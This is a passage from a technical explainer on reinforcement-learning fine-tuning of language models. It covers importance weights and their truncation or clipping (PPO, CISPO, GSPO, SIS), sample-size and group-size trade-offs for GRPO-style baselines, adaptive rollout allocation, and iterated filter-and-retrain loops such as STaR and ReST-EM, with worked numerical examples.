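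Neither number is easy to measure from the samples themselves. In the yes-or-no example, Chatterjee and Diaconis drew up to a million samples and found that the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even while the actual error was large, because the samples did not yet include the large weights. ESS is also calculated only from the sampled weights, so it can be misleadingly high for the same reason. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest tracking the largest single weight's share of the total weight and continuing to sample until the average share is below a threshold such as 1%, although they give an example in which this test also fails.

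### Accepting bias to reduce noise

The mildest remedy is to divide the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This self-normalised estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as n grows. For rewards between −1 and 1, Agapiou and colleagues bound the bias by 12(1 + χ²)/n. In the 17 × 3 example at 0.9, the bias with 100 samples is only about 0.001, and the standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.018, which is lower than with 100 fresh samples. The effective sample size of 61 doesn't reflect this improvement because it doesn't depend on the rewards. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) makes both points in general. Self-normalising helps little once a single weight dominates, because the estimate is then roughly the reward of one response.

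Truncation replaces each weight with min(w, c) for some cap c. This limits the influence of any one response but introduces a bias that does not shrink with more data. With a cap of 1.5, the estimate in the example converges to 0.75 instead of 0.9.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well truncated weights correct for old samples. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for 40 updates on number puzzles. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with samples from the current model. With samples from the untrained model throughout, it rose to 20.9% when per-token weights were capped at 2 and fell to 0.2% without weights. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted runs differed from on-policy runs about as much as on-policy runs differed from each other, until the effective sample size dropped below half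 at update 11. The normal approximation predicted this drop three updates too late because the real weights had a heavier tail.

A developer can also shrink all the weights toward 1 instead of cutting off the largest ones. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, choosing the largest α that keeps the effective sample size above a target. If the log weights are normal with s² = 5, a target of 37% requires α = 0.45. The weighted samples then represent a policy between q and π_θ, with probabilities proportional to q^(1−α) π_θ^α. On mathematics problems with very old samples, TETPO outperformed strong baselines.

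PPO's clipped ratio works differently, since it decides when to stop learning from a sample. For a token with ratio w_t and advantage A, PPO maximises

min(w_t A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

While the ratio is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the gradient is the importance-weighted one. It drops to zero for a token with a positive advantage once the token's ratio rises above 1 + ε, and for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. In the 17 × 3 example with ε = 0.2, the ratio for "51" reaches 1.2 when its probability reaches 0.6, and the ratio for "41" reaches 0.8 at the same time. Learning then stops until the developer draws a new batch.

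The band is relative, so it restricts rare tokens the most: a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, describes the consequences. Words such as "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a correction, were rare in the base model. Clipping removed them from training after the first of 16 updates on each batch. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the weight but keeps the gradient:

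average of min(w_t, c) · A · ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

with the weight treated as a constant. This is truncated importance sampling applied to each token, and MiniMax accepts that the cap makes the gradient slightly biased. Trained on the same mathematics data, a 32-billion-parameter model reached a given score on the 2024 AIME in half as many steps with CISPO as with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit. MiniMax kept the method for its next models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

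### One ratio per token or one per response

PPO, GRPO and CISPO all use a separate ratio for each token. This avoids multiplying the ratios across the whole sequence, which can make the product explode, but it corrects only the choice of each token given the text before it. The text before and after that token still comes from the old policy.

Per-token ratios can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the old policy solved an equation by one of two methods. The first succeeded 50% of the time, because of arithmetic slips, and the second 60%. Training has since reduced the slips, so the first method now succeeds 90% of the time, but its success rate in the old samples is still 50%. The per-token ratio on the choice of method does not change that rate, so the update favours the second method. The ratio for the whole response would correct the error because it gives more weight to attempts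 without slips.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) bounds the difference between the two gradients. The bound grows with exp(D) − 1, where D is the sum of |log w_t| over the response. For 500 tokens with ratios w_t of 1.02, exp(D) − 1 is about 20,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) goes back to one ratio per response, but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

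(w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T).

Lambert argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. The exponent 1/T keeps the weight manageable. A 500-token response with a ratio of 1.02 at every token gets a weight of 1.02 instead of about 20,000. But the result is no longer an importance weight for the current policy. It is the same kind of tempering as in TETPO, with α fixed at 1/T, and it leaves the weights of 500-token responses almost equal. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) also points out that giving all the tokens in a response the same weight blurs the differences between them.

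If GSPO's weights are almost equal, removing them should change little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model by setting the weights to 1 and keeping GSPO's clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from clipping, which ignores responses that have drifted too far.

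### Selective Importance Sampling

Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), which Li and colleagues introduced in July 2026, borrows from rejection sampling, a way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. SIS accepts each stored token with probability w_t/M, where w_t is the token's ratio of new to old probability and M is the largest such ratio among the possible tokens at that position. An accepted token is distributed exactly as if the current policy had sampled it after that prefix, so SIS sets its weight to 1. A rejected token keeps its ordinary ratio, clipped or not, depending on the method that SIS is added to. To save time, SIS searches for M only among the old policy's most likely tokens, and it adds about 1% to the time of a training step.

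Li and colleagues argue that setting the accepted weights to 1 introduces no bias. That is true of the accepted tokens, but SIS also keeps the rejected ones, which rejection sampling ordinarily discards. In the 17 × 3 example, with each answer treated as a single token, M is 1.8 when the current model gives "51" a probability of 0.9. SIS then accepts all 50 copies of "51" and about 6 of the 50 copies of "41", so 90% of the accepted answers are "51", which matches the current model. But the weight of "51" has dropped from 1.8 to 1, so the average reward over all 100 samples is 0.5, the same as with no correction. SIS is better understood as a soft form of truncation that pulls large ratios towards 1.

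A biased update can still train the model better than an unbiased one if it has much less noise. Li and colleagues compared most of these methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, changing only the weight, and averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Weight on each token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 47.3 |
| Unlimited per-token ratio | w_t | 48.1 |
| GRPO | w_t, clipped | 49.1 |
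| DAPO | w_t, clipped with a higher upper limit | 51.2 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response, clipped | 52.4 |
| CISPO | w_t, capped, gradient kept | 54.4 |
| SIS with unlimited ratios | 1 if accepted, otherwise w_t | 51.8 |
| SIS with GRPO | 1 if accepted, otherwise as GRPO | 52.6 |
| SIS with DAPO | 1 if accepted, otherwise as DAPO | 55.1 |

Reweighting alone adds less than a point, and the larger gains come from the treatment of extreme ratios. SIS clearly improves on plain GRPO, but its lead over CISPO is doubtful. When Li and colleagues varied the number of candidate tokens in the search for M, SIS with DAPO scored between 54.2 and 54.6, level with CISPO. With their default of ten candidates, SIS with GSPO scored 52.3, no better than GSPO alone. They also reused each batch for up to 16 updates, and accuracy fell as reuse increased, with or without SIS, though the SIS runs remained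 more accurate than their baselines.

### Why small steps are safer

One justification for clipping comes from trust-region methods, which keep each new policy close enough to the old one that the old samples are still reliable. This justification does not depend on estimating the new policy's reward accurately.

For every prefix, the old samples contain information about how much better each next token did than the average, when the old policy went on to finish the response. Call this the old advantage, A_q. The true improvement is

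J(π_θ) − J(q) = Σ_t E_{prefix∼π_θ} E_{y_t∼π_θ}[A_q(prefix, y_t)].

Per-token weights correct the average over next tokens but not the average over prefixes, because the stored prefixes still come from the old policy. The prediction from old samples therefore omits how a change at one position affects the value of a change at a later position.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the update moves at most a fraction δ of the probability between tokens at any position. By position t, the two distributions over prefixes differ by at most (t − 1)δ, and the inner average is at most δ in size. The total error over T tokens is therefore at most T²δ². The predicted gain is roughly proportional to δ, so it shrinks more slowly than the error bound as the step gets smaller. A small enough step in a direction with a positive predicted gain must therefore improve the policy.

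This guarantee covers only tiny steps. For 500 tokens and δ = 0.01 (the earlier 2% shift), the bound is 25, which is useless for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires δ = 0.0002. PPO's 20% band per token is far wider than the worst-case bound allows, and it presumably works in practice because most tokens' probabilities barely change.

Bai and colleagues derive a similar limit from the ratios. If every token's log ratio can be as large as ρ, the ratio for a whole response of T tokens can reach e^(Tρ), so ρ has to shrink in proportion to 1/T. Their guarantee without a penalty uses ρ = 1/(8T), or 0.00025 for 500 tokens. They can use ρ = 0.5 at any length if they penalize KL divergence from the sampling policy and correct for the effect of reward baselines. This assumes that each round uses fresh data and that the model fits its objective closely.

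Bai and colleagues also tested CISPO's update, which bounds the weights but does not limit how far the policy can move. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches and buys over many steps, it scored 0 in all three runs. A method with PPO-style clipping and their own method with the KL penalty both scored 74.8 out of 100. CISPO's good results on mathematics therefore may not carry over to tasks where each action changes what the model sees next.

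### Responses that were never sampled

Like the weights in SFT, importance weights can't add a response that q never produces. Peshkin and Mukherjee avoid this problem by assuming that every policy can produce every sequence. A language model meets that assumption in principle, since it gives every token some probability. But many developers sample only from the most likely tokens, which gives all other tokens zero probability.

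A very small probability is hardly better. Suppose the current policy gives a correct solution a probability of 0.5, while q gave it one in a million. The solution earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the true expected reward is 0.5. Out of 1,000 batches of 1,000 old samples each, about 999 do not contain the solution and give an estimate of 0. The remaining one contains it with a weight of 500,000 and gives an estimate of 500. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 0.5, but no single batch gives an estimate close to that value.

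The effective sample size does not reveal the problem either. In the 999 batches without the solution, every response has about the same weight, 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1, and self-normalising hides this by rescaling them to average 1.

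## How many samples does an estimate of expected reward need?

Even samples from the right policy give only a rough estimate of expected reward if there are few of them. If the rewards for a prompt have standard deviation σ, the average of n independent rewards has a standard error of

σ/√n.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 0.2, σ is 0.4, so increasing the number of responses sixteenfold, from 8 to 128, reduces the standard error fourfold, from 0.14 to 0.035.

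Detecting a small improvement therefore takes many samples. To separate a success rate of 22% from one of 20% by two standard errors, a developer needs about 3,300 responses from each policy. Low success rates are also hard to estimate. Eight failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate up to 31%.

Developers usually want the expected reward over many prompts, and the prompts add noise of their own. With B randomly chosen prompts and n responses to each, the variance of the overall average is

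V_between/B + V_within/(Bn),

where V_between is the variance of the success rate from one prompt to another, and V_within is the average variance of the rewards for a single prompt. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and the developer can afford 1,024 responses.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.014 |
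| 128 | 8 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.052 |

The best way to estimate expected reward is to sample one response to each of many prompts. Training methods sample several responses per prompt because they also need a baseline.

### Noise and mismatch bias

The standard error covers only the luck of the draw. If the samples come from the wrong distribution, their average settles on the wrong number, and more samples only bring it closer to that number. The typical error (root mean square) of an unweighted average combines both parts:

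√(bias² + σ²/n).

In the 17 × 3 example, once the probability of "51" has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, an estimate from the stored samples has a bias of 0.4. An estimate from a single fresh response has a typical error of 0.3, so it is better than an estimate from a million stored ones.

The comparison reverses if the policy has barely changed. If the probability of "51" has risen only from 0.50 to 0.52, the bias is 0.02, and 10,000 stored responses are about as accurate as 590 fresh ones. Reweighting can remove the bias, but the formula then needs something like the effective sample size in place of n.

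### Group averages as baselines

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of all n responses to a prompt. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) is a version of the plain policy gradient that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other n − 1. Excluding the response's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline is then independent of the response it applies to.

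The choice matters less than it may seem. If r_j is the reward of response j, m is the average of the whole group and m₋ⱼ is the average of the others, then

r_j − m = ((n − 1)/n) (r_j − m₋ⱼ).

Using the full average therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 7/8 in a group of eight. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a developer can undo this by changing the learning rate.

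GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect. In a large group, this division multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.05, so prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves count for more than they do in the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of expected reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

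Zhou and colleagues also show that the leave-one-out gradient is an average over all pairs of responses in the group, in which each pair contributes

½ (r_i − r_j) (∇log π_θ(y_i | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_j | x)).

A pair of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. If one is right and the other wrong, the pair raises the probability of the right one and lowers that of the wrong one.

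### Groups that give no signal

If all the responses in a group succeed, or all fail, every pair is tied and the gradient for that prompt is zero. With independent responses, this happens with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

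The probabilities for success rates of 0.95 and 0.99 are the same as for 0.05 and 0.01.

Groups whose samples all get the same reward waste computing time, but they do not bias the leave-one-out gradient. At a success rate of p, an average fraction 2p(1 − p) of the pairs in a group have different rewards, whatever the group size. At a success rate of 0.05, about two thirds of groups of eight contribute nothing, and the remaining third contribute correspondingly larger gradients. Larger groups give the same average gradient but spread it more evenly over the updates.

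When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small groups also weaken the average update. A group's contribution is proportional to √(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of successes in the group. At a success rate of 0.05, the average of this quantity over groups of eight is only 54% of its value in a very large group. Small groups therefore remove much of the extra weight that the division is meant to give hard prompts.

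Zero-signal groups are common. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of prompts gave no signal in training runs on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. If 35% of groups give no signal, filling the batch takes about 1.5 times as many prompts.

Two experiments show the effect of group size on this waste. *Search-E1* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. Cutting the group size from five to three lowered its score by 0.9 points, though some of that loss may have come from a later training stage, which also needs groups with both outcomes. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies, gets a signal from same-outcome groups by also scoring how well the robot performed. With 512 attempts per update in every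 run, it helped most at a group size of 8 and made almost no difference at 32, where few groups had a single outcome.

### Splitting a batch between prompts and responses

More responses per prompt give a better baseline, but in a batch of fixed size they leave room for fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues split the mean squared error of the gradient into three parts:

P/B + R/(Bn) + Q/(Bn²).

P is the noise from the choice of prompts, R is the noise that would remain even with a perfect baseline, and Q is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If the batch has N = Bn responses in total, the error becomes

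(nP + R + Q/n)/N.

The middle term does not depend on n. As n increases, one of the other two terms grows and the other shrinks. If we treat n as continuous, their sum is smallest at n = √(Q/P). N does not appear in this formula, so the best group size for the gradient depends on the model and the prompts but not on the batch size.

The exact group size may not matter much. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured the cosine between GRPO's estimated gradient and a much more precise reference gradient, where 1 means they point the same way. With 4,096 responses per batch, a group size of 16 came within 0.015 of the best cosine on mathematics problems and on simulated control tasks.

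### Keeping the best of n

In filtered training, n also determines how strict the selection is. Suppose a developer samples n responses, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on it. Let u be the share of the source's responses that a given response beats. If there are no ties, keeping the best of n multiplies the response's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the KL divergence from the source:

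log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when ties are common. In the 17 × 3 example with both answers equally likely, keeping the best of eight gives "51" with probability 0.996, and the KL divergence is 0.67 rather than 1.20.

For large n, each doubling of n raises the bound by about 0.69, so moving far from the source by selection alone soon requires a very large n. Stricter selection also relies more heavily on the scores.

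If the scores are noisy, the highest-scoring response wins partly on quality and partly on luck. Suppose eight responses are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be 1.4 above the true quality on average, and with 64 responses it will be 2.3 above. If quality varies as much as the noise does, the winner of eight is better than the average response by 1.0, but its score is 2.0 above average. With 64 responses, these figures are 1.7 and 3.3. A larger n therefore finds better responses but also overstates their quality by more.

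The average score of all n responses does not have this problem. A developer can estimate how good the winners are by scoring them again, provided the errors in the second score are independent of those in the first. Fresh human judgments may meet this condition, but a reward model that overrates a response will overrate it again.

An exact checker does not overrate any sample, but the best of n is still a poor measure of ordinary performance. A model with a success rate of 0.2 has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. This probability is called pass@8, and it measures what the model can achieve with repeated attempts.

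### How the best group size changes with the budget

Gradient error is only a proxy for what developers care about, which is how good the model becomes for a given amount of sampling. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested this on three models with four to eight billion parameters, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. They measured the budget in responses:

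budget = prompts per batch × group size × number of updates.

Cheng and colleagues ran most of their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved the easy problems in 30–60% of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6%. They tried group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and batches of 32 to 1,024 prompts, with a cap on the total batch size. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of responses per batch, because a constant rate made learning slow with large batches and a rate directly proportional to the number of responses made it unstable.

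With small groups, reward on held-out problems rose quickly and then stalled, while with larger groups it rose more slowly at first but kept rising. The group size that gave the highest reward therefore increased with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems with 32 prompts per batch, it stopped rising at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On hard problems it levelled off sooner. With a training set of only 500 problems, it stopped rising at 256, and larger groups led to overfitting.

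Larger groups mainly raised the share of easy problems that the model solved in all four attempts and the share of hard problems that it solved at least once in four. The result on hard problems fits with the need to find a rare success before learning from it. Very large groups were a poor use of the budget on hard problems, though, because many of their responses went to problems that the model still could not solve. The comparison between the two sets is imperfect because Cheng and colleagues used a KL penalty and a bonus for varied responses only on the easy problems, although they report that the trend did not depend on this choice.

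The size of these groups is surprising, because theory for a single problem favours small ones. In the analysis that Cheng and colleagues adapt, the remaining error after t updates is roughly

a/(nt) + b/t,

where a and b are constants. For a fixed budget nt, the first term is the same for every n and the second is smallest when n is 1. They suggest that training on many problems at once changes the answer, because an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a success rate near zero. At the same budget, groups of 128 left the success rates more even than groups of 8 did.

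In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues sampled 256 responses per prompt, used all of them to calculate the baseline, and trained on a random 64. The result was about the same as sampling and training on 64, while training on all 256 was better than either, so the gain did not come from a better baseline. They attribute it to broader exploration, but the experiment does not separate this from the lower noise of a gradient that averages four times as many responses.

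The rise in the best group size also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that it does not depend on the training budget. The results differ partly because Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of prompts in their main comparison, so larger groups also meant larger batches. But on easy problems, they found the same shift towards larger groups when they fixed the total batch size and allowed more updates. They attribute this shift to overfitting, since training with more prompts per batch repeats each problem more often. Zhou and colleagues' error formula does not account for overfitting.

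Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar pattern with group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on seven-billion-parameter models. Groups of 32 were best when the number of distinct problems was fixed. For a given amount of computing, small groups were better when that amount was low and large groups were better when it was high.

Large groups look better than this in studies that do not equalise the budget. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) raised the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 64, and accuracy rose by 4 to 17 percentage points across six combinations of model and dataset. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) kept the number of updates at 8,000 and raised the group size from 4 to 16, so each update used four times as many responses. Accuracy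 on a single attempt rose by only 0.37 points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 1.93 points. The comparison used one run per setting. At a fixed budget of responses, *SALT* (2026) reports diminishing returns for GRPO and DAPO as the group size rises from 2 to 256, and attributes them to responses whose gradients cancel out.

### When groups of five did as well as groups of 64

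In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) got a result that seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with GRPO on school mathematics problems, using groups of 5 or 64 samples per problem with all other settings the same. One training set contained 10,000 problems that the model solved in at least a quarter of 64 attempts before GRPO, and the other contained 10,000 that it solved in at most an eighth. They stopped each run when accuracy on held-out problems levelled off.

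Both group sizes reached similar peaks on both sets. Models trained with groups of 64 learned more from each problem, but groups of 5 needed much less compute to reach comparable accuracy. The advantage of groups of 5 was largest on the hard problems when Bansal and colleagues measured pass@8, which doesn't fit well with the idea that hard problems need large groups to find rare successes. But for pass@1, the gap narrowed as training went on, and groups of 64 eventually matched or passed groups of 5. This narrowing agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that small groups lead at first.

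The designs differ in several ways that could explain the rest.

| | Cheng and colleagues, main comparison | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Group sizes | 8 to 2,048 | 5 and 64 |
| Prompts per batch | 32 | 512 |
| Responses per batch | 256 to 65,536 on easy problems | 2,560 and 32,768 |
| Learning rate | Rises with the square root of responses per batch | The same for both |

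The number of prompts is probably the most important difference. With 512 prompts, even groups of 5 give a batch of 2,560 responses, ten times the smallest batch in Cheng and colleagues' main comparison. Averaging over so many prompts already removes much of the noise, so larger groups have less left to remove. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the best group size levelled off at about 16 with 1,024 prompts per batch, though they caution that their cap on batch size may have contributed.

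Using the same learning rate for both sizes also favoured the small groups. The square-root rule would have given groups of 64 a rate 3.6 times as high as groups of 5. Instead, the groups of 64 used 12.8 times as many responses for each update without taking larger steps. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, however, because Tan and colleagues also kept it constant and still found that larger groups did better at high budgets. The largest group Tan and colleagues tested was 32, and Bansal and colleagues tested nothing between 5 and 64, so a group of 16 or 32 might have done better than either 5 or 64.

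Neither study varied model size, batch size and learning rate separately enough to establish how much each matters. The number of responses per batch seems a better guide for developers than the group size alone. If a batch already has hundreds of prompts, groups of 64 or more responses may help little.

### Giving uncertain prompts more samples

All these experiments used the same number of responses for every prompt. A developer can instead divide the batch unevenly, with more responses for the prompts the model is most likely to learn from.

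Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this by minimising gradient noise. They assume that a response's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient. The variance that a prompt contributes under RLOO is then proportional to

p(1 − p)/(n − 1).

For a fixed number of responses, the total is smallest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so prompts with success rates near one half get the most responses. If three prompts with success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 share 30 responses, they get 16, 10 and 4. The true success rates are unknown, so the method, called VIP, predicts them from earlier results on the same and similar prompts.

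Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an average of eight responses per prompt. Adding VIP to RLOO raised pass@32 on the 2024 AIME from 18.3% to 30.6% and average accuracy from 3.4% to 9.7%, but these gains probably overstate VIP's benefit. Adding VIP to Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 34.6% to 33.6%. Without VIP, Dr. GRPO scored 16 points higher than RLOO, even though the paper's formulas for the two methods differ only by a constant factor when all groups are the same size. Differences between runs or in implementation may therefore be as large as the gain from VIP. Most comparisons across the other models and budgets favoured VIP.

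Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, aim to find successes instead of reducing noise. Their method, HORA, draws eight trial responses for each prompt. It first assumes that all success rates are equally likely, then updates this with the trial results. It gives each further response to the prompt where it most increases that prompt's chance of at least one new success. If three prompts had 0, 4 and 8 successes in their trials and 72 responses remain, HORA gives them 57, 11 and 4. The prompt with four successes gets only 11 because another success there is almost certain after a few attempts.

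With the same total number of responses, HORA had about the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO, but it raised the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) by up to 13.3 points. The gain fits HORA's purpose, since pass@1,024 depends mostly on problems the model rarely solves. VIP would give few responses to a prompt it predicts the model will almost always fail, so the two rules can make opposite choices about the hardest prompts.

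AERO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, also saves computing on the training step. If a prompt's first eight responses all fail, AERO samples more, stopping as soon as one succeeds. It then discards many of the incorrect responses before training. With the same sampling budget as GRPO, 16 responses per prompt, AERO trained on an average of 4.6 and used about 48% less computing in total, while its accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's.

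AERO also keeps some responses from groups that still have no success. It replaces the group average with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of successes and n is the number of responses, so a group of eight failures has a baseline of 0.1 and each response has a negative advantage. Making failures less likely raises the probability of success on average, because the probabilities must add up to one, but it gives the model no example of a successful response.

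## What does drawing new samples after each round change?

A model that fails all eight attempts at a problem has no correct solution to learn from. If training on other problems improves it, a second batch of attempts may contain one. Many methods therefore repeat a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a checker or a reward model.
3. Discard the low-scoring responses, or give each response a weight.
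4. Train on what remains, usually with ordinary SFT.
5. Go back to step 1 with the trained model.

A round is one pass through the loop. It can be as short as one update or as long as a full training run. The samples are fixed within a round, so the model's outputs drift away from them until the next round replaces them.

Drawing new samples after each round fixes the problem in the earlier two-lever example, where filtered SFT stopped at a two-thirds probability of pulling the right lever. Suppose the agent collects a second batch with this improved policy. Two thirds of the pulls are right pulls, which all succeed, and one third are left pulls, half of which succeed. Right pulls make up 80% of the successes, so training on them raises the probability of pulling right to 80%. A third round raises it to 89%. Each round doubles the odds of pulling right, so the agent approaches the best policy,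 which it could never do by training longer on the first batch.

### Early versions of the loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn step-by-step reasoning from problems that came with answers but no worked solutions. They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples. In each round, the model wrote one solution per problem, and they kept the solutions that reached the right answer. When it got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked again, then added the successful second attempts to the training data with the hint removed. To avoid overfitting, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the new data each round, rather than the previous round's model. The resulting model wrote the next round's solutions.

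On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. On GSM8K, STaR scored 10.7% and the fine-tuned GPT-J scored 5.8%. Removing the hints lowered STaR's CommonsenseQA score to 68.8% but made little difference on GSM8K. Without hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems.

A hinted solution is off-policy because the model wrote it with information it won't have later. Hints can therefore lead the model to correct answers it would almost never find unaided. But *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early experiments, hints also led to many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

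Singh and colleagues dropped the hints and drew more samples in a method called ReST-EM. It is named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting samples and fitting a model to them. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, using MATH and APPS, a set of programming problems. In each round, they drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and trained the original model on them.

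ReST-EM simplifies an earlier method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST). ReST adds human-written examples to each batch and trains on the batch several times, raising the score threshold each time, which has no effect when scores are only 0 or 1. ReST also continues training the latest model, whereas ReST-EM restarts from the original. When Singh and colleagues trained on APPS both ways, the results on APPS were similar, but restarting from the original did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

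Reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT, works in small batches and keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *RAFT* (2023) interprets this as repeated learning from best-of-n selection. In theory, the selection compounds across rounds. If no scores tie and the model fits every round exactly, three rounds of keeping the best of eight responses use 24 samples per prompt and produce the same policy as keeping the best of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. A real model trained on one response per prompt fits each round far less exactly.

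| Method | What it keeps | Model that each round trains | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Correct solutions, including hinted ones | Original | 16 on arithmetic, 36 or more on GSM8K |
| ReST | Responses above a rising threshold, plus human-written examples | Latest | Several |
| ReST-EM | Correct solutions, at most ten per problem | Original | Three helped on MATH, one on APPS |
| RAFT | The best response to each prompt | Latest | Many small ones |

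Restarting from the original model does not undo earlier rounds, because the latest model still generates the training data. These methods date from 2022 and 2023. Most reinforcement learning now draws new samples every few updates, but long rounds are easier to analyse.

### How repeated rounds add up

Suppose that each round samples from the latest model, weights each response by exp(r/β), and fits the result exactly. Then

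π₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(2r(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". After K rounds,

π_K(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(K r(x, y)/β) / C_K(x),

where C_K(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Shu and colleagues prove this for repeated rounds of BOLT, their weighted form of SFT. The formula is the earlier closed form for the best KL-penalised policy, with β/K in place of β. Every round therefore weakens the penalty for leaving π₀, although the developer never changes β.

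To draw new samples but keep the first round's target, a developer can multiply each weight by π₀(y | x)/π_k(y | x), where π_k is the latest model. The new samples then improve only the estimate of that target.

With exact rounds, expected reward never falls. Its slope with respect to a = K/β, which measures how far the process has gone, is the variance of the reward under the current policy. So progress on a prompt stops when all the responses the model still gives earn the same reward.

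Three rounds at one value of β lead to the same policy as a single round at a third of that value, but the extra rounds give the developer better samples along the way. For example, suppose a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.72. Each exact round then multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), or about 4, so the success rate rises from 5% to 17%, then 46%, then 77%.

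Reweighting from a success rate of p to one of p′ has

1 + χ² = p′²/p + (1 − p′)²/(1 − p),

and dividing the number of samples by this gives the effective sample size.

| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Samples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5% | 77% | 24 | 2.0 |
| Round 1 | 5% | 17% | 8 | 6.0 |
| Round 2 | 17% | 46% | 8 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | 46% | 77% | 8 | 5.7 |

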